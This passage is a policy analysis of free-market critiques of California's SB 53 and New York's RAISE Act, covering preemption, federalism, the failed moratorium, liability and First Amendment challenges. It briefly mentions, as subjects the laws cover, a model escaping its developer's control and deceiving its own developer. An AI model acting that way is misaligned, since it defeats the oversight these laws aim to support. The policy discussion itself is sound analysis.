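The Reason Foundation reached a similar verdict on SB 53 without asking for preemption in return. Its paper *California's AI law works by staying narrow* called the law a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. It approved of requiring disclosure and incident reports instead of technical rules or permission before release, because companies would keep room to experiment. It also liked the law's use of existing national and international standards instead of new Californian ones, and expected the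 reports to give legislators the information to write better rules later. The foundation condemned RAISE, however, mainly for the power it gave to the executive.

The foundation praised SB 53 partly for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms, but that description does not fit the law very well. The law's main duties concern catastrophes, which companies have to plan for before any has occurred. Only the incident reports cover things that have already happened. The law may be a reasonable way to find out whether the danger is real, but that is a different argument from the foundation's.

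The foundation worried that the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would become outdated. It cited an estimate that algorithms double in efficiency about every 16 months. At that rate, in four years a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would need only about 1.25 × 10^25. It would escape the law, while the older, less efficient model would still fall under it. Only the legislature can change the threshold.

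Ball's spending test avoids that problem, but its threshold of $1 billion over three years will cover more companies as the industry spends more, and the draft gives no agency the power to raise it. Still, a spending figure is easier for legislators to understand and update than a measure of training compute, as Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued.

The foundation also worried that the reporting would become a formality. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter, whether or not anything has changed. If officials only file these summaries, companies will learn to write ones that meet the requirement but contain nothing useful. The foundation thought the law's value would depend on whether the Office of Emergency Services analysed the reports and shared what it learned. It warned that if the reports became routine filings, legislators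 might turn to heavier regulation. Libertarians who accept SB 53 therefore have a reason to want California to enforce it competently.

### Who decides whether a safety plan is good enough

Ball's case depends on the difference between requiring companies to disclose their practices and dictating those practices. In his essay, he described his draft as a law that "does not regulate the development of the technology itself". This appeals to market liberals because officials with little expertise would not rule on whether a company's precautions were adequate.

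SB 53 keeps to this distinction fairly well, and safety advocates have criticised it for doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law would let a large company say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The group also notes that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. It preferred RAISE, then still in its June version, because that text required protocols to be reasonable.

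The criticism is largely correct. A California Assembly committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" in its analysis, though it noted that large developers must create and implement a framework as well as publish it. A company must address the subjects the law lists, but the law sets no minimum level of care. Companies also have a reason to promise little, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking a strict commitment but not for making a weak one. Supporters of disclosure expect public criticism to push companies toward stronger commitments, but that depends on someone reading the documents.

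Ball's own draft allows more government judgement than SB 53 does. It requires a company's safety framework to contain criteria for stopping training or release, so a company without any would have to adopt some rather than just report that it had none. The company could set them so high that they never apply, but someone would still have to decide whether a vague paragraph counted as "criteria". That would be the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency, which enforces both disclosure duties in the draft.

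The Commission could also write rules. Ball's examples are mostly technical, such as how to count users and format documents, and he required any rules to be narrow. But another clause lets the Commerce Department publish voluntary guidance on evaluations, mitigations and security controls, and lets the Commission incorporate it into its binding rules "where appropriate". A future Commission could argue that a company's safety framework was incomplete unless it addressed each recommended safeguard. A court might hold that this went beyond the purposes of a disclosure law, but the company would be defending the content of its framework against a government standard, which Ball had set out to avoid.

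Courts would also judge adequacy. If a model caused serious harm, a plaintiff could use the company's published framework, and those of its competitors, as evidence of what a careful developer does. Transformer made this point about SB 53, and Ball had said much the same about safety plans on the podcast after the veto. He regards it as an advantage, because a court would assess one company's conduct after an actual injury and with evidence from both sides, while a regulator would have to approve precautions in advance against harms that might never happen. Ball cares more about when the government judges a company, and which institution does it, than about keeping government judgement out altogether.

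The argument for disclosure also depends on legislators judging later whether disclosure is adequate. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to have enough information to choose between regulating AI and leaving it alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought frontier regulation should, at least for now, mainly reduce uncertainty about the risks. The Reason Foundation hoped that California's reports would help legislators refine their laws. None of them said what a report would have to contain to justify stricter rules or repeal of the disclosure duty.

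## The case that the rules are sound but belong to Congress

In *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, published in October 2025, Hodan Omaar approved of what SB 53 requires but thought the law should have come from Congress rather than California. She works at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Both organisations favour innovation and usually oppose rules that would slow it, but they are not libertarian, and the foundation argues for public research funding and industrial policy. Omaar is therefore not one of the market-liberal analysts, though several of them share part of her position.

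### A law Omaar would have accepted from Congress

Omaar praised incident reporting because it lets regulators learn from real failures instead of relying only on audits before release. She called whistleblower protection simple and effective, and she preferred SB 53's published frameworks to the yearly outside audits in SB 1047. Her modest complaints about the text were that the revenue threshold singles out companies by size instead of risk and that the compute threshold misses smaller but capable models. She still thought a federal version could have been a net gain. She slightly overstated the law's burden by describing a duty to notify the state before each release, when SB 53 requires a published report.

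Her verdict changed because a state had enacted it. Supporters of SB 53 say a California rule is close to a national one because 32 of the 50 leading AI companies are based there. Omaar answered that companies must follow the rules of every state where they operate, and that other states would borrow California's idea but write their own scope, definitions and enforcement, as they had with privacy law. She concluded that state action on AI safety "creates fragmentation that harms innovation by definition". "By definition" is too strong, because the harm depends on how much the laws differ, and New York later copied most of SB 53's wording.

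She also thought SB 53 made a federal law less likely. Its defenders present it as a temporary measure until Congress acts, because it allows for federal preemption. But Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the push for preemption, oppose any national framework modelled on California's. Omaar expected them to treat the state's provisions as the Democrats' opening demand, although former Trump officials had proposed similar transparency rules. The evidence since then is mixed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 that combines such rules with three years of preemption, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the sponsors had not yet formally introduced it.

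Finally, Omaar argued that a state cannot compel developers beyond its borders. This is hard to reconcile with her first argument, because developers would not face fifty sets of rules if other states could not bind them. In practice, a state can impose duties on companies that do business there. Her point about misuse was stronger. California has little power over someone in Ohio who uses a Californian model to plan an attack, and it cannot represent the United States abroad.

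### Thierer's complaint about many state laws

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made this argument to a House Judiciary subcommittee on 18 September 2025, eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53. He said more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York (Thierer 2025). He asked Congress to replace this "patchwork" of differing state rules, which a national company must meet all at once, with a single framework.

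Thierer argued that a company with a national product has to learn what each state requires, even where the states have the same aim, and that their bills define terms such as "high risk" differently. He thought small firms would suffer most, as he had argued about SB 1047. He also argued, as he and Ball had against that bill, that the strictest state ends up setting the rule for everyone. He quoted the legal scholar Dan Burk, who had made this point about the internet in 1997. If the strictest standard prevails, no state can experiment with less regulation.

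One of these harms can occur without the other. If every company followed California's rule everywhere, the country would have one standard, but most people living under it would have had no say in it. With disclosure laws, a company can often satisfy several states by publishing one document that covers everything they require.

The numbers behind the argument are weak evidence about disclosure laws. Most state AI bills fail, and those that pass deal with subjects as different as deepfakes, hiring and chatbots. The R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* (2025) cites a forecast that Colorado's AI law, which concerns discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions about people, could eliminate 40,000 jobs and reduce output by $7 billion by 2030. The forecast covers the effects of one state's demanding law, not the cost of having different laws in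 different states.

Thierer's testimony doesn't mention SB 53 or RAISE. He faulted the number of state rules and their reach across state lines, but he didn't object to any clause in either law. Still, he wanted Congress to expressly preempt state regulation of frontier labs and models, which would have displaced both laws. Like critics of SB 1047, he argued that states lack expertise and classified intelligence. Under his proposal, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would oversee frontier safety through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said Congress could also consider "light-touch" federal rules, possibly including new transparency requirements. Omaar called federal regulation necessary, while Thierer said only that Congress might find some useful.

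He came closer to her position in 2026, in *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, an R Street Institute article he wrote with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. They called the California and New York laws "more moderate than their previous iterations" but objected to the two states setting national standards for labs outside their borders. Governor Hochul had invited this objection by boasting that RAISE set the "national standard", three months after she told Bloomberg TV that differing state rules were no model for inspiring innovation.

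Frazier and Thierer thought Congress could "easily federalize those standards" by letting the federal centre establish similar guidelines. But if those guidelines were voluntary, they would cover the same subjects as the state laws without the duty or the fines that enforce it.

### Frazier's constitutional argument

Frazier, then an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, testified at the same hearing. He based the division of authority on the founders' reasons for abandoning the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that loosely joined the states before the Constitution. He argued from three principles (Frazier, 2025).

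Frazier began by claiming that the federal government alone is responsible for matters affecting the nation's economic and political stability. He considered frontier AI such a matter, partly because AI has made it easier for malicious people to create and use biological weapons. He concluded that states may not step in even if the federal government fails to act. He thus accepted much of the danger that the state laws address and used it as a reason to keep states out. The weakest step in his argument is the one from national danger to exclusive federal authority. He counted contagions among the emergencies that called for stronger central powers, yet American states have imposed their own quarantines since the founding.

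Next he argued that a state's authority ends at its border, however large its economy. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was. Frazier argued that AI models differ from pork. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest differently, but a developer cannot afford a separate, months-long training run for each state, so a change made to satisfy one state ends up in the model that everyone uses.

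This objection is strong against a rule that dictates how a company trains a model or forbids its release. It has little force against a transparency-only law, even one like SB 53 that requires a large developer to follow the framework it has written. In their 2026 article, Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that some AI rules may not change the model offered nationwide, and said only that it is hard to separate those rules from the ones that do. For a duty to publish or report, the distinction is fairly easy to make.

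His third principle was that political authority rests on the consent of the people. If California's legislature shapes a model, people in other states live under decisions by lawmakers they cannot vote out. He acknowledged that other regulations, including California's emissions rules, already have this effect, but argued that losing access to the best AI would matter far more.

Frazier concluded that developing frontier models is a national undertaking and that states may regulate how people use them locally. He allowed states to "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts", though he meant contexts of use. Like Thierer, he named neither SB 53 nor RAISE in his testimony, referring only to "contradictory and vague laws in California, Colorado, and New York". He had already criticised RAISE's text in an article that June.

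### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. The ban was a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. It would have covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. Thierer had proposed a similar moratorium in 2024, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Frazier argued in the magazine *Governing* that a moratorium would give federal agencies "breathing room" to develop a comprehensive framework.

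In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) thought the clause would at least bar state laws that set special standards for the design, performance, data handling or documentation of AI systems, or that imposed liability, taxes or fees specifically on them. A duty to publish a safety framework is a documentation rule aimed at AI, so neither SB 53 nor RAISE could have operated during the ten-year moratorium.

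The clause spared laws that treated AI like any comparable technology. A state could still enforce its statutes on fraud, civil rights, privacy and defective products against an AI company. It could also pass new ones if they applied equally to other systems doing the same job. In Frazier and Thierer's example, a state could not write a rule against lending discrimination that covered only AI, but it could tighten its rules for all automated lending decisions. States could also remove obstacles to AI and streamline permits. Federal law would continue to apply, and Congress could add to it at any time.

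Opponents feared the clause would have a wider effect. An article in Just Security warned that it might stop states from adapting even negligence and consumer fraud law to the particular problems of AI. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that the clause did not define "regulating", and thought courts might read any ambiguity in the states' favour.

They named RAISE and a similar Illinois bill as examples of the fragmentation they wanted to prevent. They wrote that the two bills together would subject developers to separate reporting requirements and regular outside audits, with costs that would add up for smaller labs and startups. The earlier print of RAISE required the audits, but the version passed later that month did not, and the act's spending threshold made startups a poor example.

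Supporters used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with 51 votes instead of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Senate rules bar provisions that have no real effect on the budget, so the Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, thought a revised draft probably put the whole $42.5 billion programme at stake. Cruz then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*), but Blackburn abandoned the deal.

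On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had failed. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the threat to the grants. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, Blackburn said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. She objected to blocking state laws without federal ones to replace them, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat preemption combined with a federal standard.

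Another attempt that autumn, through the annual defence bill, also stalled. Reason (2025) reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise thought the bill was not the best place for it. President Trump then signed an executive order in December, and the Justice Department set up a task force in January to sue states over their AI laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order.

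### If Congress bars state law and enacts nothing

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, a reply to Frazier and others, law professor Peter Salib (2025) warned that a ban on state laws would leave no American law aimed at AI catastrophe. He saw little prospect of federal safety rules because the Trump administration opposed them. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* accused Frazier and Thierer of presenting a false choice, arguing that the real alternative to a patchwork of state laws was almost no lasting federal AI law.

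Frazier and Thierer answered that existing law would still apply, and that Congress had preempted states before without replacing their rules. They cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred state laws that kept companies out of the telephone business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access. The tax law is the better precedent, because the 1996 act also placed detailed federal duties on established telephone companies, such as connecting their networks to those of competitors.

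Relying on existing law makes sense for someone who thinks it is enough. A court can award damages after an AI system injures somebody, but general negligence law does not require a developer to publish its safety plans or tell the state that a model has deceived its own developer. Anyone who values those duties, as Omaar does, would lose them under a ban on state AI laws that put nothing in their place. She avoided this problem by asking for a federal statute with the same provisions.

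A federal ban on state AI laws that puts nothing in their place may also be unconstitutional. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempts, and reads Supreme Court precedent as forbidding Congress to bar state legislation unless a federal scheme regulates private conduct. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, traces the doubt to *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*. In that 2018 case, the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting but did not forbid the betting itself.

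Defenders of a moratorium could reply that it gives developers a federal right to operate free of state AI rules. In *Murphy* the Court said the Airline Deregulation Act gave airlines a similar right, and Thierer cited that act as a model. But airlines still had a federal safety regulator, so the comparison better supports preemption with a federal rule than preemption alone.

### If only one state has a law

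Salib also replied that a single law cannot be a patchwork. No state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk in June 2025, so RAISE would have had no similar state law to conflict with. Later states could copy RAISE more easily than write incompatible versions, and Congress could still step in if bad laws multiplied. Bullock (2025) similarly argued in *AI Federalism* that no single action could settle how authority over AI is divided.

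This refutes the claim that the first law creates conflicting duties, but not the complaint about reach, since one state acting alone can still set terms for everyone. That complaint was strong against the release ban in RAISE as passed, and is much weaker against SB 53.

Omaar's worry also still partly holds, because she was predicting what would follow the first law. Andreessen Horowitz, an interested party, held the same view. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, told Reuters that the "biggest danger" of SB 53 was the precedent of states taking the lead, according to Industry Insider. A harmless law can set a harmful precedent, but a delay by Congress does harm only if Congress would find it harder to replace several state laws than to block the first. Neither Omaar nor McCune gave much evidence for that beyond the partisan mood. AI companies might even press Congress harder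 once they had several laws to comply with.

### Why writers who favour decentralised government want one rule

Libertarians usually like having many governments, because people can compare their policies and leave places with bad ones. Some of the analysts saw that this conflicts with leaving AI rules to Congress. In the R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, a self-described "big advocate for federalism" thought a federal approach was better in this case because the internet is national.

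Thierer argues that federalism means a division of responsibilities, not "states' rights". The R Street Institute's November 2025 essay explains that the Constitution leaves local matters to states and trade between them to Congress because, under the Articles of Confederation, the states had damaged one another with protectionist rules. On this view, a national market protects individuals from fifty governments, and barring states from interfering with it limits their power without necessarily adding to federal power. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* likewise calls such a ban consistent with federalism. The foundation also approved of SB 53's narrow design, although a moratorium like the House's would have blocked that law.

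The answer is also that state experiments restrain government only if people and companies can escape a bad one. A developer with a single national model cannot easily escape, and a Cato Institute post warns that a company might withhold a product from the whole country to avoid breaking one state's law. This reasoning is persuasive for release bans, and it would apply equally to a state that tried to force a release.

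This is less true of disclosure. People in every other state can read a framework published in California, and their own legislatures remain free to require nothing, though the company may pass on its compliance costs to customers elsewhere. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg argues that independent legislatures working in parallel will find ideas that a single regulator would miss. He wants Congress to set minimum rules for catastrophic and cross-border risks and let states go further. Thierer and Frazier reject that arrangement for frontier models because the strictest state could still set terms for the rest.

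A single federal rule also carries a risk for people who distrust government, because if Congress adopted something like SB 1047, no American developer could escape it by moving to another state. Frazier's testimony is compatible with such a law, since he wanted the federal government to govern the "direction and pace of AI advances." He and Thierer wrote in 2026 that there should be "some limits" on how far federal agencies go, but did not specify them.

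## The case against any law aimed at AI developers

Omaar would have accepted SB 53's duties if Congress had imposed them. Other critics objected to the duties themselves, so a federal law imposing them would have addressed only some of their complaints. Most of their detailed writing dates from June 2025 and concerns New York's RAISE Act, which then still contained the release ban.

The New York State Senate printed the first text of the RAISE bill in March 2025, before versions A and B. That text required a yearly outside audit and capped fines at 5 percent of the computing cost of a developer's frontier models, or 15 percent for repeat violations. An article that gives fines of $5 million to $15 million is therefore applying the March percentages to a company that spent $100 million on computing. Several critics relied on a text one or two versions old, so parts of their case were out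 of date almost at once.

### Whether the model is the right thing to regulate

Will Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, came closest to rejecting the whole approach. Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published the article on 11 June, the day before the State Senate passed the bill. He called the bill's aim admirable but thought it was wrong to treat AI models as the main place to intervene. He believed the real danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons lay in access to the materials for making them.

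Someone who wants to build such a weapon needs knowledge, equipment and dangerous materials. The argument is that if the materials are the hardest to get, guarding them protects people even when a model gives away the knowledge. Guarding them also protects against an attacker who uses a foreign model or no model at all, which no duty on American developers can do.

The objection applies only to the weapons half of the definition of critical harm in RAISE as passed. The other half covered a model that commits, with no meaningful human intervention, what would be a crime if a person did it, and many such crimes need no scarce material. SB 53 and RAISE as amended both kept weapons assistance in their definition of catastrophic risk, alongside cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits on its own, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Rinehart's point therefore still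 applies to one of the dangers the final laws cover, but not to the others. A legislature could also restrict materials and still ask developers what they test for.

Rinehart also argued that the best safeguards increasingly operate outside the model. Training a model to behave well mostly prevents accidents, such as bad advice, and does less to stop deliberate misuse. He cited the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that people can use even a "safe" model maliciously. Companies therefore add content filters, human oversight and real-time monitoring. Rinehart concluded that the market was already ahead of the bill.

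But RAISE did not require a developer to put its safeguards inside the model. The text as passed required "appropriate safeguards" and defined a safety protocol to include organisational measures, so a filter or a monitoring team could count. Rinehart's observation matters more for open models, because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot make others keep its filters and monitors. If the safeguards that work best are outside the model, an open developer loses them on release, and the release ban would have been especially hard on such developers. SB 53 and RAISE as amended leave the choice of safeguards to the company, so this objection applies to neither.

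Rinehart also asked why a developer still had to meet a separate test of reasonableness before release if an independent auditor had certified that it followed its protocol. The March text contained this duplication. The auditor had to assess compliance with the whole section, including the release ban, and so would have had to judge whether risks were unreasonable. The attorney general could then have disagreed in court, and nothing in the text protected a developer that had passed its audit. A defender could reply that a yearly audit is little evidence about a model released a month later. Version B removed the audit and RAISE as amended removed the reasonableness test, so the overlap is gone.

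Rinehart's case against record-keeping was weaker. RAISE as passed required a developer to keep its unredacted protocol and detailed test records for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. He asked why a company with working protocols should have to do this, but investigators would need the records mainly when the protocols had failed. Both final laws require much less. A developer must keep for five years whatever it redacts from a published document.

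### Vague standards and the officials who would apply them

Frazier's *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025) focused on the bill's drafting. The article, published on 3 June, describes yearly audits and fines of $10 million and $30 million, which matches version A. Frazier objected to the bill's definition of a safety protocol, under which a protocol had to set out "reasonable protections and procedures" that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". Researchers and companies had proposed many such procedures but agreed on none, so courts would be the first to decide which ones met the legal standard.

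Frazier once clerked on the Montana Supreme Court, and he thought state judges rarely got the training they needed for highly technical cases. Later courts tend to follow early decisions, so a judge's misunderstanding of the technology could become settled law. He also doubted that a developer could know before release whether a model posed an unreasonable risk, because models can have unexpected abilities and interact unpredictably with other models.

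Anyone who would rather leave AI to existing law faces a version of the same problem, because negligence cases also depend on the word "reasonable" and go before the same judges. The release ban would still have been harder to apply, because the judge would have had no actual injury to investigate. Ball saw having an injury to examine as the advantage of relying on negligence law.

Frazier did not argue that existing law was enough. He wrote that people harmed by AI would struggle to prove what a developer should have foreseen and what had caused the harm. He wanted technical standards, auditing practices and safety research alongside liability, with the federal government in the lead. He was therefore arguing more against this kind of state law than against every law aimed at developers.

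Hochul made much the same complaint about specificity when she signed the bill, and the amendments removed both the reasonableness test and the release ban. The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles ten subjects. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists the same ten but requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York can fine a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, so a company could still argue with the attorney general about how much detail is enough, but that is much less uncertain than whether a model is too dangerous to release.

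In the duties to publish, the word "reasonable" now mainly helps the developer. An inaccurate statement does not break either law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Both laws also open with findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". The laws attach no penalty to that phrase, but a lawyer suing a developer for negligence might quote it.

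Frazier also predicted that enforcement would help the largest companies. They could treat a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business, while the same fine might bankrupt a smaller lab. An attorney general with few staff might also prefer to sue small labs because they have fewer lawyers. His examples of overstretched regulators included a California privacy agency that missed its rule-making deadlines and EU countries thought unlikely to spend scarce money on enforcing the AI Act. These examples are evidence that enforcement can be late or limited, but they don't show that officials target small companies. An attorney general who wants publicity might instead sue a well-known company.

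The final laws largely remove the threat to small labs by limiting fines for publication and reporting failures to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The worry that a rich company will simply pay the fine has become more serious, because a first fine of $1 million is only about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue even for a company just above that line.

He objected to audits on practical grounds, because he thought there were too few qualified auditors and that courts in different states might interpret similar laws so differently that each state would need a separate audit. Neither Version B nor either final law requires audits. Developers must still describe in their frameworks how they approach using outside assessors, and report how much those assessors were involved with each new model, but the laws set no minimum level of involvement.

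The Reason Foundation, which approved of SB 53, condemned RAISE for leaving the executive branch to make decisions that it thought belonged to the legislature. The act contained no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for judging when a risk was unreasonable. The foundation concluded that the attorney general would decide this with little public say. It noted that even Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that supports regulation, had called some of the definitions "overly broad/unclear".

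The text as passed gave the attorney general less power than that. The attorney general could sue for a fine or a court order, but a judge would decide whether a risk was unreasonable. The bill gave no agency power to write rules, so the rule-making and comment periods that the foundation mentioned would not have existed. The power to choose whom to sue still matters, because a company facing a $10 million fine may accept the attorney general's view rather than go to trial. It is also hard to see what more precise standard the legislature could have written, because nobody knows how to measure a model against a limit such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass casualties.

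The foundation's complaint applies more strongly to RAISE as amended. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, an authority that DWT calls "broad". The act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the office's costs. The office decides what information the statement must contain.

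That is much milder than a licence requirement, though it reads like one. The text gives the office no grounds for rejecting a developer as unsafe, and the fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of costs. Still, opponents of government by agencies have more to object to here than in version B, which created no agency.

### Blame for other people's crimes

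Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* raised Chau's main objection to SB 1047 against New York's RAISE Act. It claims that the act would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models, even after strangers had modified them, and would require developers to prove they were not to blame. It compares this to holding Ford responsible when a criminal drives one of its trucks to a crime scene.

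The claim about proof does not match the bill. Even the March text presumed that a developer had not caused another person's harmful act, and version B narrowed the exceptions. Version B also confirmed that a developer could argue that someone else was responsible. Under its wording, developers were responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Ford would be safe under that standard, because no reasonable change to a truck stops people from driving it to a robbery.

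The bill also went further than the analogy suggests. The release ban applied even if no one was harmed, so a developer could have faced a fine because a judge thought a stranger was too likely to commit a crime with its model. Developers of open models had the most to fear, as they had under SB 1047.

Industry made a related argument. In *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, a post on the trade-association blog Disruptive Competition Project, the law professor Martin Ebers objected that RAISE put every duty on developers and none on the companies that fine-tune a model, build it into a product or use it, although those companies are often better placed to see the risks. The EU's AI Act spreads duties along that chain. Ebers also criticised RAISE for mandating audits, which version B did not do, although he reported that some New York legislators were still pressing for them. Yet he accepted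 some baseline duties for developers that SB 53 does not impose, including red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and screening users' requests to block help with bomb-making.

Neither final law holds a developer responsible for a user's crime. Both define catastrophic risk partly by what a model contributes to other people's acts, but the duty they attach to that risk is to plan, publish and report. The Alliance for the Future ended its article by recommending incentives for transparency and support for independent audits. It did not say whether it would accept a legal duty to disclose, but its main objection does not apply to such a duty.

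### The thin opposition to SB 53

Market-liberal writers published little against SB 53 itself. Transformer reported that technology companies were still "quietly pushing back", though less loudly than in 2024. The Cato Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (another free-market think tank in Washington) and *Reason* magazine seem to have published no critique of the law's text. CalMatters' page on the Abundance Institute, Chilson's organisation, shows that it opposed three other Californian bills, including one on independent verification organisations and one on automated decision systems, but lists no position on SB 53. Those records cover testimony and letters to committees, so a missing entry does not mean approval.

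The main exception is the R Street Institute's commentary on California's 2025 session. It opens by warning that publishing detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and impose heavy compliance burdens, and adds that "some argue" the law penalises paperwork instead of harmful outcomes. The author then discloses that ChatGPT wrote most of that passage, and says he cannot take issue with it. In his own words, he wants government to regulate AI "as little as possible", because officials cannot keep up with companies and rules about paperwork help firms with powerful lobbyists. Even so, he considers most of the new Californian laws manageable, and his sharpest criticism is of a vetoed bill on children's use of chatbots.

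Industry also made the paperwork complaint. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes an analyst writing for the Chamber of Progress, who said that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". It also reports OpenAI's warning that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to California's 1970 environmental review law, which builders blame for years of litigation. The comparison fits SB 53 poorly, because private groups bring many of the CEQA lawsuits, while only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking SB 53's publication and reporting duties.

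The worry about trade secrets is not strong either. SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Most of what every frontier developer has to publish with a new model is ordinary, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A company that already includes this information in a system card, a document describing a model and its testing, does not have to write a separate document.

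These organisations were probably quiet partly because they had other priorities. Several of them spent 2025 arguing for federal preemption, which could have overridden SB 53 along with many other state laws. Ball and the Reason Foundation, who might have led the opposition, agreed with the law's central duty.

### Whether the state may compel the disclosure

A free-speech objection would apply to even a light law. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and a law that requires a company to publish a document compels speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) includes SB 53 and RAISE among the laws that may have this problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote the paper for LawAI, a legal research institute that is not market-liberal, and they think well-drafted transparency laws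 can survive a First Amendment challenge.

The outcome depends heavily on which test a court applies. Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Courts allow more regulation of commercial speech, such as advertising, under the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It lets the state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most disclosure laws pass it.

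Courts have made the lenient test harder to qualify for since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, reasoning that abortion was a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, then blocked two more Californian laws under strict scrutiny. One made social media companies report on how they moderated subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The other made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, which the court thought forced businesses "to opine on" harmful content. Courts have also treated scientific disputes as controversy, striking down mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate for that reason. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule requiring phone shops to warn customers about radiation.

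These cases suggest that some parts of SB 53 are more likely to survive a court challenge than others. A company that publishes safety procedures it already follows is stating a fact about itself, and the social media ruling suggested that a state may require companies to disclose existing policies. Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more vulnerable, because experts disagree about those risks and companies must use the state's definition of them. SB 53 reduces the problem by letting each developer set its own thresholds. No company has to say that its product is dangerous, and one that thinks the risk is tiny can publish that opinion. Safety advocates criticise this flexibility, but it would help California defend the law.

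The leading case is a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a different law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, finding that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. But he applied the intermediate test and warned that xAI might still win. A brief filed that July in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026) argues that the Ninth Circuit should use the lenient test instead. Training data is easier to describe in plain facts than catastrophic risk is, so a win for California would help SB 53 less than a defeat would hurt it.

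Opponents of AI regulation have made the compelled-speech argument mostly about other laws. In slides for Kentucky legislators, John Coleman (2026), of the free-speech group FIRE, listed risk assessments among the AI disclosure requirements that raise compelled-speech problems. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* discusses compelled disclosure in bills that would make speakers label text or images created with AI. R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* and TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* defend free speech for AI outputs, which SB 53 does not regulate.

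No market-liberal analyst seems to have argued in detail that the safety disclosures in SB 53 or RAISE violate the First Amendment. *AI and the First Amendment*, from the investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes a related argument that disclosure mandates may be unconstitutional if their cost makes it harder for companies to compete with larger rivals. SB 53's revenue threshold largely answers that argument.

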